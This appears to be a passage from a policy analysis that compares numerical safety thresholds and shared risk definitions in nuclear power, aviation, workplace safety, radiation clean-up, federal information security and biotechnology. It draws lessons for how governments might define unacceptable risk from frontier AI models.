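Applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. The firm adds that probabilistic risk assessment is central to Part 53, while under the older rules it mostly supplements other evidence. So the NRC now relies more on the method but has not set a single compulsory target. AI developers similarly write their own thresholds. The large difference is that a nuclear applicant needs the NRC's approval before it can build.

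A good argument against making such a number binding is that estimates change with new knowledge, so a plant could suddenly be breaking the law because analysts revised an earthquake estimate. But without a binding number, two reactors may end up with different targets, and the public has to trust the regulator to notice if one is too lax.

That trust is now under strain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC and told it to reconsider its model of radiation risk, in which every dose adds to the chance of cancer in proportion to its size. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the order weakens the NRC's independence and challenges long-standing safety principles without tested replacements, partly to supply electricity for AI. If the NRC decided that small doses were harmless, the calculated cancer risk from the same reactor would fall, and the plant could more easily meet the unchanged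 objective of 2 in a million.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Rules for large passenger aircraft require that any system failure that would be catastrophic be "extremely improbable". Certification guidance puts this at no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight, and European guidance explains where the number comes from:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and aircraft-related causes.
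2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. A new design should do no worse.
3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 different failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
4. Dividing one in 10 million equally among 100 conditions gives one in a billion for each.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Regulators needed a figure because otherwise engineers would have to analyse every system on board before anyone could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target. With a fixed share of the target for each failure condition, the team designing the brakes can work without waiting for the rudder team.

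The target still allows some crashes. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, each with 100 failure conditions exactly at the limit, would have about nine catastrophic system failures over its lifetime.

No test could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, and add backups to lower it. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. European rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, which gives some protection when the calculated rates are too low.

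Most failures are not catastrophic, so engineers first sort them by severity. A failure's severity class determines how likely it is allowed to be and how thoroughly the developer must check any software involved.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
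| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Aviation has one of the most successful numerical safety regimes, but its regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a program with a mistake in it fails every time it receives an input that triggers the mistake. The guidance therefore specifies how carefully developers must write and test the code. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Even so, conventional aircraft software is far easier to inspect than a frontier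 AI model.

### The 737 MAX

This system depends on putting each failure in the right severity class. Boeing put one in the wrong class when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. But the company's simulations did not include the failed sensor that would trigger the activation, the confusing alerts that would come with it, or the repeated activations that could follow.

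A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The second crash came less than 22 months after the aircraft entered service, when Boeing had delivered fewer than 400. Even if all of these had flown nonstop for the whole period, two crashes would mean a rate about 300 times higher than one in a billion per hour.

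The limit of one in a billion was sound, but Boeing never had to apply it to MCAS because it had classified an MCAS failure as "major" rather than catastrophic. A major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and it is exempt from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Indonesian investigators concluded that a more severe classification should have led Boeing to avoid relying on a single sensor. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees, so an outsider was less likely to question the assumption about pilots.

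AI developers make a similar classification when they decide whether a new model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. If a company wrongly assumes that an attacker would give up after a few refusals, or that a human would notice an agent misbehaving, it can apply a good threshold correctly and still release a dangerous model. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the classification and its assumptions as well as the final test score.

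### Britain's two limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, except in extraordinary circumstances. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, who get some benefit from the risk, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

Between the limits, an operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a factory exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year and could halve this with a $100,000 valve. The factory is already under the upper limit, so if that were the only test, it would have no reason to improve. Under ALARP, it must install the valve unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the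 reduction in risk.

Nuclear operators make this argument in a safety case. Behrens and Özcan explain that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in Britain than in the United States, and that Britain's nuclear regulator judges each facility individually. This system therefore depends heavily on skilled inspectors who can tell when a company is exaggerating the cost of a safety measure.

These limits on individual risk would be a poor guide to the largest AI risks. A technology that kills about 70 people a year at random in a country of 70 million gives each person a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. So does a technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. Both are therefore "broadly acceptable", but few people would regard them as equally bad.

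Britain has a separate criterion for large accidents. The Health and Safety Executive suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The American state laws use a similar number of casualties but set no probability. The British criterion shows that a government can publish both a number of casualties and a probability, though its figure couldn't be copied unchanged into an AI law because it applies to one site and a frontier model may have users all over the world.

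### Four conditions

Numerical safety goals became usable in nuclear power and aviation because each field had failure data, a method for combining the data, fairly stable designs and a single agency in charge. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

By 1986, nuclear engineers had seen very few meltdowns but many pump and valve failures. AI developers also have plenty of data on small failures, such as filters that miss a dangerous request. But unlike the causes of ordinary valve failures, attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, so a filter's average failure rate across ordinary users is a poor estimate of its failure rate against attackers.

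Probabilistic risk assessment requires a reasonably complete list of the ways an accident could happen, and analysts must know which safeguards can fail together. WASH-1400 missed some causes of accidents even though engineers had designed every part of the reactor. Nobody designed the inner workings of a frontier model part by part, and one clever prompt might defeat several of its safeguards at once, just as a power failure can stop two pumps that share a supply. Risk models of cyberattacks, like those described earlier, use the same arithmetic but rely on experts' guesses where a nuclear analyst would often have records.

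**Reactor designs have been stable.** Most American reactors are variations on a design that uses ordinary water, so experience at one plant helps with the others. The NRC is much less confident about new types. In March 2022, it issued guidance on risk assessments for reactors that don't use ordinary water, for a two-year trial. According to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, a revised version is also for trial use. AI changes much faster, and Ziosi and colleagues blame the pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing its risks.

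**A single lead regulator.** The NRC licenses American commercial reactors and the FAA certifies aircraft. Even in the nuclear field, the NRC has disagreed with the Environmental Protection Agency about radiation limits, and the Energy Department has its own hazard categories. Responsibility for AI is split among several federal bodies and the states, and none of them has the NRC's power to refuse a licence. This is the only condition Congress could meet by passing a law, because the others depend at least partly on research and on how quickly the technology changes.

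### Is the comparison with AI any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is general-purpose. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies and other non-state actors develop much of it, that people disagree about its risks, and that its future course is uncertain.

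Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not require nuclear technology and AI to be alike. Researchers can draw on nuclear history for concepts to describe AI, examples of failed policies, and proof that governments once took radical proposals seriously. They can also learn from cases where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

Much of this dispute is about weapons and treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas in Hatz's review. Some of the objections matter less for domestic regulation. The difficulty of detecting AI abroad, for example, matters little when a government is testing models from companies it already knows. The objection that AI is general-purpose remains strong, however. The NRC could compare reactors with coal plants because both make electricity, but a model that writes software, tutors children and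 helps design drugs has no obvious alternative technology to compare it with.

Behrens and Özcan argue for borrowing from older industries. They find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set the level themselves and judge whether they meet it. The argument for having government set the level doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, and nuclear regulators found their goals helpful even while they distrusted the estimates.

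A stronger objection is that many of the worst AI scenarios involve someone who wants to cause harm, a kind of risk the NRC left out of its safety goals because it could not measure it. For sabotage, the agency instead describes an attacking force that every plant must be able to resist, including its size, weapons and inside help. It publishes the general description and keeps the details secret. AI agencies could similarly require safeguards to withstand, say, a skilled chemist with a month and $50,000, without estimating how many such people exist. They would still need to decide which attackers to include, but testers could use those descriptions straight away.

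The NRC's experience also suggests a modest use for a numerical AI goal. In 1987 its advisory committee recommended using the safety goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge particular plants. An AI agency could likewise check every year whether the combined risk from all the models that passed its tests seems to be within the level the country tolerates, and tighten the tests if it does not. A rough estimate may be good enough for that purpose even when it is much too uncertain to use in deciding whether a company may release a particular model.

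## Can one definition serve several agencies?

One definition can serve several agencies, but past attempts in the United States suggest that agreeing on wording achieves little by itself. Federal agencies have rated the security of their computer systems on a single scale since 2004, because a law requires it and NIST supplies the method. The two agencies responsible for cleaning up nuclear sites never agreed on an acceptable risk, and Congress eventually pushed them to adopt a procedure for handling their disagreement. Biotechnology regulators have shared a policy since 1986 but still apply separate laws, sometimes with odd results.

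### Radiation clean-up

The NRC's safety goals concern accidents at working reactors. After a plant closes, regulators have to decide how much radioactivity can stay in the ground. The NRC must approve the clean-up before it ends the plant's licence, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also step in under the Superfund law of 1980, which covers contaminated sites of many kinds.

In July 1997 the NRC limited the radiation dose to people who use a former nuclear site to 25 millirem a year, counting every route of exposure. A month later, EPA told its staff that the limit should generally be 15 millirem, and it applied separate limits to groundwater. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem and natural sources about 300 a year, according to *Radiation Standards* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The two annual limits therefore differ by less than the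 dose from two chest X-rays.

EPA treats radiation much as it treats chemicals that cause cancer. It aims for an added lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per person, and works out the permitted contamination from that. In EPA's memo to its staff, *Establishment of Cleanup Levels for CERCLA Sites with Radioactive Contamination*, Luftig and Weinstock (1997) equated 15 millirem a year with a lifetime risk of about 3 in 10,000, and 25 millirem with about 5 in 10,000. They concluded that the NRC's limit generally did not protect people well enough to satisfy the Superfund law.

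The NRC starts with a dose limit and then requires operators to go as far below it as is reasonably achievable. This principle, ALARA, resembles Britain's ALARP. EPA starts with a strict goal and relaxes it where local conditions justify that. GAO calls the NRC's method "top down" and EPA's "bottom up". Both methods can lead to the same clean-up, and EPA expected them to at the vast majority of NRC sites.

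The same dose can also produce different risk figures. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) used a common conversion factor, under which each 1,000 millirem adds 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A person exposed to 25 millirem a year for 70 years receives 1,750 millirem, so the added risk is about 9 in 10,000. EPA's figure for the same yearly dose was 5 in 10,000, probably because Superfund assessments usually assumed that a person lived on the site for 30 years.

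EPA's position had an obvious weakness, because its own limit of 15 millirem meant a risk three times the upper end of its stated range. Luftig and Weinstock explained that the upper end was "not a discrete line" and that a risk around 1 in 10,000 could be acceptable. That flexibility is reasonable, but it is awkward to call a risk three times the upper end protective and a risk five times the upper end unprotective.

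The NRC also objected to how EPA had introduced its limit. EPA had drafted a similar rule but withdrew it in 1996 after other agencies protested, then issued the limit in a 1997 memo that was only guidance. In a letter to EPA's head that December, the NRC (1997) disputed the memo's finding that the NRC's limits were not protective. It also complained that EPA was imposing its risk range without the "informed and open discussions" that rulemaking would have required.

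The agencies disagreed more about groundwater than about the 10 millirem. EPA applies its drinking water limits to groundwater at nuclear sites, to protect the water as a resource. It meant each limit to equal 4 millirem a year, but it calculated them with methods from the 1970s. Under newer methods, even EPA's own limits no longer equal the same dose. GAO found that the limit for iodine-129 equals about 0.2 millirem and the limit for nickel-63 about 0.02, while a few others are well above 4. EPA said it could not raise the limits that had turned out too strict, because the law forbids weakening drinking water standards.

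Other standards were inconsistent too. In 1994, GAO counted at least 26 draft or final federal radiation standards with numerical limits. The implied lifetime risk of fatal cancer was about 1 in 300 under the NRC's general limit for the public, 1 in 3,000 under EPA's air pollution limit and 1 in 40 under EPA's guideline for radon in homes. Some variation makes sense, since a limit on one source should be lower than a limit on all sources together. GAO still concluded that the agencies did not agree on how much risk was acceptable.

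More research was unlikely to produce one soon. Scientists had no conclusive evidence of harm below a total dose of about 5,000 to 10,000 millirem, so GAO called regulation at much lower levels "essentially a policy judgment". Coordination bodies had not helped much. A federal council on radiation policy, created in 1980, lasted only until the next administration. A committee of 18 agencies followed in 1984, and a steering committee led jointly by EPA and the NRC was set up in 1995. EPA had had a mandate to advise the president on radiation policy since 1970, but one of its officials told GAO that it had historically not taken the lead.

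### What the disagreement cost

The table shows agencies' estimates of the cost of cleaning soil to different levels, in millions of dollars. The last column uses limits of 1 to 5 millirem, depending on the site.

| Site | 100 millirem a year | 25 millirem | 15 millirem | Strictest level studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada Test Site | 35 | 131 | 240 | 1,003 |
| Brookhaven Laboratory waste facility | 15.9 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 64.5 |
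| Typical nuclear power plant | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| Typical metal extraction plant | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.33 | 13.86 |

Moving from the NRC's limit to the EPA's would have added $109 million to costs at the Nevada site, but only about $100,000 at a typical power plant. GAO reported that meeting drinking water standards for groundwater at a laboratory in Idaho might add several hundred million dollars.

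For many power plants, not knowing which agency would make the final decision was probably worse than the stricter soil limit. In 1999 EPA questioned whether the NRC's standards were adequate at plants in Maine and Connecticut that were already closing down. The work went ahead on the assumption that it would satisfy both agencies. Maine had meanwhile imposed its own limit of 10 millirem, plus 4 for groundwater. Hospitals also faced overlapping rules on radioactive emissions. According to GAO, industry representatives estimated in 1990 that complying with both agencies' rules would cost about $100 million a year, though they had an incentive to estimate high.

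The dispute over Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, ended differently because a 1992 law required the NRC's limits for the repository to be consistent with EPA's. EPA proposed 15 millirem with separate groundwater limits, and the NRC proposed a single limit of 25 millirem for all exposure. When EPA issued its final standard of 15 millirem in 2001, the NRC adopted it, though the agencies had not resolved their difference of principle.

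### The 2002 memorandum

No law settled the matter at ordinary clean-up sites. In 1999 the House Appropriations Committee urged the agencies to reach an agreement, and they signed one in autumn 2002. Under EPA and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, EPA normally defers to the NRC. The NRC must consult EPA in three situations:

- Radioactivity in the groundwater exceeds EPA's drinking water limits.
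- The NRC is considering restrictions on the site's later use, or alternative clean-up criteria.
- Soil contamination exceeds the values in an agreed table. For caesium-137, these are 6 picocuries (a measure of radioactivity) per gram for housing and 11 for industry.

EPA has 90 days to reply. The NRC can reject its advice but must explain why. If senior managers cannot settle a dispute within 90 days, either side can take it to the agency heads.

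Neither agency changed its limit. By 2007 they had consulted on eight sites, according to *Memorandum of Understanding Between U.S. EPA Superfund and U.S. NRC*, an EPA conference paper. With the table of soil values, officials knew when to consult each other without having to agree on an acceptable cancer risk.

The arrangement pleased few people at the time. In *Memorandum of Understanding Between EPA and NRC*, Greeves (2002) noted that House report language was already calling for a new version the day after the NRC signed. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, disliked the memorandum because it let radioactivity remain on sites after their operators were freed of liability. The group added that the NRC and the industry seemed unhappy because EPA still had a role.

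The two limits have since moved further apart. In 2014 EPA lowered its figure from 15 to 12 millirem because newer estimates showed that 12 carried the 3 in 10,000 risk previously attributed to 15. A national AI definition should likewise fix the tolerated risk and let test thresholds change with the evidence.

WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to abandon ALARA while keeping its dose limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using the principle. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC did not accept that there is a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, and it kept the model of radiation risk that Trump had told it to reconsider. But NRC staff had relied on ALARA to defend the 25 millirem limit, because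 it meant actual doses would be as far below 25 as was reasonably achievable. If the final rule removes ALARA from clean-ups too, EPA will have a stronger case that the NRC's limit is too lax.

### One scale for government computers

Federal information security is a much better example of a shared scale. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required NIST to write standards for rating government computer systems by the harm a breach could do. NIST published the scale in 2004 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, and agencies cannot waive it. The table's last column gives the number of security measures, or controls, that NIST currently lists as the starting point for each level.

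| Level | Harm from a breach | Harm to people | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor | 149 |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | 287 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries | 370 |

Managers separately rate the loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the information), integrity (someone changes it) and availability (nobody can use it). FIPS 199 includes the example of a system that controls the electricity supply of a large military base and holds both sensor readings and routine office records. False or missing readings could be disastrous, so the managers rate integrity and availability as high. They first rate confidentiality as low, then raise it to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system works.

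A second standard, FIPS 200 (2006), combines the three ratings by taking the highest, which makes the power system "high". The managers then take the 370 controls that NIST's catalogue lists for that level and adjust them to fit the system. Of the lists for the three levels, only this one includes penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. A companion guide lists what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test for each control. Finally, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate.

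NIST has written down each step from the words "severe or catastrophic" to a particular test. AI testers have nothing comparable. But the scale measures only how bad a breach would be, not how likely, and each agency's official still decides how much risk to accept. Leaving those two questions out of the scale probably made agreement much easier. EPA and the NRC, for example, both wanted to prevent cancer but disagreed about what probability of it was acceptable.

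The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one another's security assessments of cloud services. An independent assessor checks a company's service against the security controls for its level. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can rely on the same evidence. Each agency still makes its own decision, but since December 2022 the law has required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Congress probably added this requirement because agencies did not readily trust each other's work.

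Agencies have reused FedRAMP authorisations unevenly. In December 2019 GAO reported that the number of authorisations at 24 large agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in two years. However, 15 of the agencies said they did not always use the programme, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP.

Two agencies can also rate similar payroll systems differently, because "limited", "serious" and "severe" have no numbers attached. NIST publishes recommended ratings for common types of information, but agencies can depart from them. National security systems, which the 2002 law put outside NIST's authority, use the same three levels but keep the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. If the military base's power system counted as a national security system, it would keep its moderate rating for confidentiality and could end up with a different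 set of controls.

Critics have long complained that agencies treat the process as paperwork. The State Department's chief information security officer told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of security documents for about 150 systems. That is $1,400 a page, and much of the material was soon out of date. Some agencies did not even complete the paperwork. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' records, found 11 major systems running without a valid authorisation. The following year the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people.

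*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to study whether similar ones could make AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse. It found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and gaps in security were more common.

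One option from Mitch and colleagues is a version of FedRAMP for AI, in which developers would need authorisation at a low, medium or high level before selling to the government. They rate it medium for both security and likely compliance. It would cover only developers that want federal business, and very strict requirements might deter some of them. Mitch and colleagues expect a compulsory regime created by Congress to achieve more security, at a higher cost to the industry.

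Agencies already share a label for the AI they use themselves. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires them to identify "high-impact" uses, which affect people's rights or safety, and to manage the risks of those uses more carefully. In FedScoop's *AI risks can’t be avoided, must be managed, NIST official says*, NIST's Martin Stanley praises this approach but warns against "a whole ton of paperwork" and six-month approvals. Because the label depends on what an agency does with a model, the same model can be high-impact in a benefits office but not in a laboratory experiment, and the label can't be used to determine whether the model is too dangerous to release.

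### Biotechnology's shared policy

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which covered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), EPA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Officials had decided that existing laws were adequate without a new biotechnology statute.

The framework gave the agencies some important common rules. They would judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by whether it was made with genetic engineering. They adopted common definitions of some types of organism that needed review, and the framework named a lead agency for products that fell under more than one. A 1992 policy statement added a shared test of unreasonable risk, under which an agency should use its discretion to regulate only where the value of the risk reduction would exceed the cost of the extra oversight.

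Each agency still had to apply its own statutes. For corn engineered to produce an insecticide, USDA considers whether the plant could harm other plants, EPA regulates the insecticide, and FDA is responsible for food safety. This division is reasonable, but one agency's decision can depend on another agency to enforce it. In 1998, EPA approved a variety called StarLink for animal feed only, because it might cause allergies in people. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells. GAO reported in 2008 that six unauthorised releases of engineered crops were known to have occurred since 2000, and that the three agencies had no coordinated programme for monitoring crops after they reached the market.

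The statutes could also override the shared principle. USDA had authority over plants that might be pests, so it could review crops engineered with genetic material from plant pests, which developers often used. In 2011 USDA concluded that it could not regulate a weedkiller-resistant grass because the company had engineered it without any such material. A grass with the same resistance would have required a review if it had been engineered by the usual method. In this case, the technique mattered more than the product, the opposite of what the framework intended.

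The White House ordered an update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in 2015 because the system had become hard for the public to understand and for small companies to navigate. The 2017 version used tables and worked examples to explain the agencies' roles but did not change the statutes. Later that year, responsibility for a mosquito engineered to reduce wild mosquito populations moved from FDA to EPA. FDA had treated the mosquito as carrying an animal drug, while EPA could treat it as a pesticide. In 2020, USDA tried to base its rules more on a plant's traits, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024. A shared policy can only help agencies choose among the options their laws already give them.

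### Grading the hazard and the safeguards

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the significant effects of an accident could reach. In category 1 they could extend beyond the site, in category 2 to other parts of the site, and in category 3 only to the area nearby. A 1992 standard defined these categories by radiation dose, and then by the amount of material that could cause that dose. Category 3 began at the amount that could give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10,000 millirem, which was 8.4 grams for plutonium-239. The department must approve a safety analysis for every facility in the three categories, and greater hazards require more detailed analysis.

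The department later revised its estimates of how plutonium spreads and how much harm it does, which raised the category 3 threshold to 38.6 grams. A laboratory at Los Alamos could then hold more than four times as much plutonium without entering category 3. The wording of the definition stayed the same, just as the risk EPA tolerated stayed the same when it lowered its dose limit to 12 millirem.

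Biosafety levels are closer to what AI agencies might use, because several institutions share them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for dangerous microbes that can spread through the air and often have no vaccine or treatment. Its safeguards include full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Laboratories could run routine tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but needed level 3 to grow it.

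The manual that describes the levels is only advisory. NIH makes its own containment rules a condition of research grants, while CDC and USDA regulate laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens. A private laboratory with neither federal money nor a listed pathogen may have no federal duty to follow the levels. GAO warned in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for overseeing high-containment laboratories. Each AI agency could likewise use its existing powers to enforce a shared scale, but a developer not subject to any of those powers could ignore it.

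### The agencies that test AI

Several of the agencies involved in testing AI have powers over some part of the problem, but their powers barely overlap.

| Agency | Main relevant powers | What it could do with a shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Writes standards and measurement methods; does not regulate developers | Write the common method and the baseline estimates |
| NSA | Gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems | Derive its classified hacking threshold from the public limit |
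| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Gives binding directions to civilian agencies about their networks, and mostly advice to private companies | Restrict how civilian agencies connect risky models to their networks |
| Energy Department | Runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and controls nuclear secrets | Set nuclear tests and safeguards for its own laboratories |
| Health agencies | Approve medical products, fund research and oversee work with listed pathogens | Supply biological risk estimates and attach conditions to grants |

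None of these agencies has a general power to stop a company from releasing a frontier model. A president could order them all to use one definition in their tests, much as the budget office did with "high-impact" uses, but the order could not change the purposes for which Congress gave them their powers. FDA, for example, must judge a medical AI product by its safety and effectiveness for patients, and could not reject it just because the underlying model exceeded a national limit on help with chemical weapons.

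A legal duty is therefore the most valuable thing Congress could add. Information security has one, and the biotechnology framework shows how far agencies can diverge without one. Congress could keep the duty narrow by requiring every federal test of a frontier model to use the national definition and report results in the same units, while leaving each agency's other responsibilities unchanged.

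The common method matters nearly as much. Luftig and Weinstock wanted clean-up decisions to express radiation in the same risk units as chemicals, so that staff could add the two. AI agencies would likewise need to share baseline estimates and a rule for uncertain results. Otherwise, they could disagree about the same model as much as EPA and the NRC did about 25 millirem.

Even with a common method, some disputes would remain, and someone needs the authority to settle them. The TRAINS taskforce brings many of the agencies together, but the radiation committees did that too. The 2002 memorandum is a better model because it specifies what triggers a consultation, how long each side has and who decides next. But its timetable would be far too slow for AI, because EPA alone gets 90 days to reply, three times the maximum review period for a covered frontier model.

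## When is a definition too vague?

A definition of unacceptable risk is too vague when two competent testers can correctly apply it to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Broad wording can still work. American air pollution law has relied on a very broad phrase since 1970, and it works because the law also requires an agency to turn the phrase into a number and revisit that number on a schedule. Broad phrases worked much less well in workplace safety, chemicals regulation and New Zealand's building code, where judges or the building trade ended up deciding what the words meant.

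### What precision costs

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver distinguishes three qualities of a well-written rule. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it fits its purpose.

His example is a rule on when airline pilots must stop flying. A retirement age of 60 is clear, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some unfit younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to fit the purpose, but people will interpret it differently. Tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and experience could be clear and accurate but hard to use. The table below applies the same three approaches to invented rules on releasing an AI model.

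| A developer may not release a model that... | Clear? | Easy to apply? | Fits the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores above 70% on a set chemistry test | Yes | Yes | Poorly, since the score is only a proxy for danger |
| poses an unreasonable risk of mass death | No | Only on paper, since each decision needs a full risk assessment | Yes, if everyone agrees on what is unreasonable |
| has one of 200 listed combinations of test scores, safeguards and types of access | Yes | No | Fairly well, until the list goes out of date |

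Diver would choose between such rules by adding up, for each rule, the harm from evasion and wrong results and the effort of writing and applying it. Bright-line rules suit agencies with thousands of small cases, and offences that are easy to conceal. Flexible or intricate wording is better where mistakes do serious harm. He also expects licensing standards to be looser than prohibitions, because a licensing official must predict the effects of something large and complicated.

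Most of Diver's factors favour flexibility for a hazard that is rare, severe and changing, though he does not discuss such a hazard himself. Few frontier models come out each year, each release decision resembles a licensing decision, a mistake in either direction is serious, and a precise rule would need constant amendment. Severity is also a reason for clarity, because a developer can evade a rule more easily when its meaning is open to argument. His framework therefore seems to favour a flexible standard for release decisions and strict, simple rules for anything a developer could hide, such as the theft of a model's weights.

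Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asks when to work out what a law requires. Lawmakers work out a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a court works out what a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to interpret it, so a rule saves work overall when it covers situations that come up often.

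Suppose a precise definition of unacceptable AI risk costs $20 million in research and negotiation, and saves $500,000 in expert and legal work each time someone judges a model. It pays for itself after 40 judgments. If one agency tests ten frontier models a year, that takes four years, and the definition may be obsolete by then. If four agencies each test all ten, it takes one year. Agencies would use the definition every time they judge a model, even if disasters are rare, so several agencies sharing a definition can justify making it more precise than one agency could alone.

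Kaplow's analysis also shows why the severity of harm matters. Courts can work out what careful driving means from thousands of minor accidents, but a ruling after a pandemic that a developer took an unreasonable risk comes too late to prevent the harm. A standard for catastrophic risk is therefore of little use unless somebody applies it before release.

Vague wording can also have political causes. Diver observes that a precise rule exposes a choice between competing values, which gives opponents something to attack. Vagueness also lets legislators agree quickly and leaves agencies and courts to interpret what they wrote. Companies already in a market may like vagueness too. American television stations long benefited from opaque standards for renewing their licences because few challengers would risk the expense, and only 17 contested hearings took place between 1961 and 1978. A leading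 AI developer with a large legal department might similarly benefit from a vague safety standard.

### "Safe" workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. It required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to ensure, as far as feasible, that toxic substances did not seriously harm any worker's health. Congress did not specify how much risk, if any, a "safe" workplace could involve.

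OSHA filled the gap with a policy that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe, so limits should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit.

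Justice Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might well be. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working lifetime as its guide. This is the nearest thing to a national limit on workplace cancer risk, although Stevens gave the figure only as a hypothetical example.

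In 1987, after workers had waited nine years, OSHA again adopted the benzene limit it had chosen in 1978, this time with estimates of the risk. It calculated that 45 years of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 part per million would cause about 10.

The decision did not require an exact probability, and it allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions. OSHA could also study records of workers who had died of leukaemia, whereas an AI agency that had to prove a "significant risk" before acting would have no such records for a model-assisted pandemic. A developer could then challenge every step of the agency's risk model in court. A law that sets the tolerated probability and specifies how to treat uncertainty would give the developer less to dispute.

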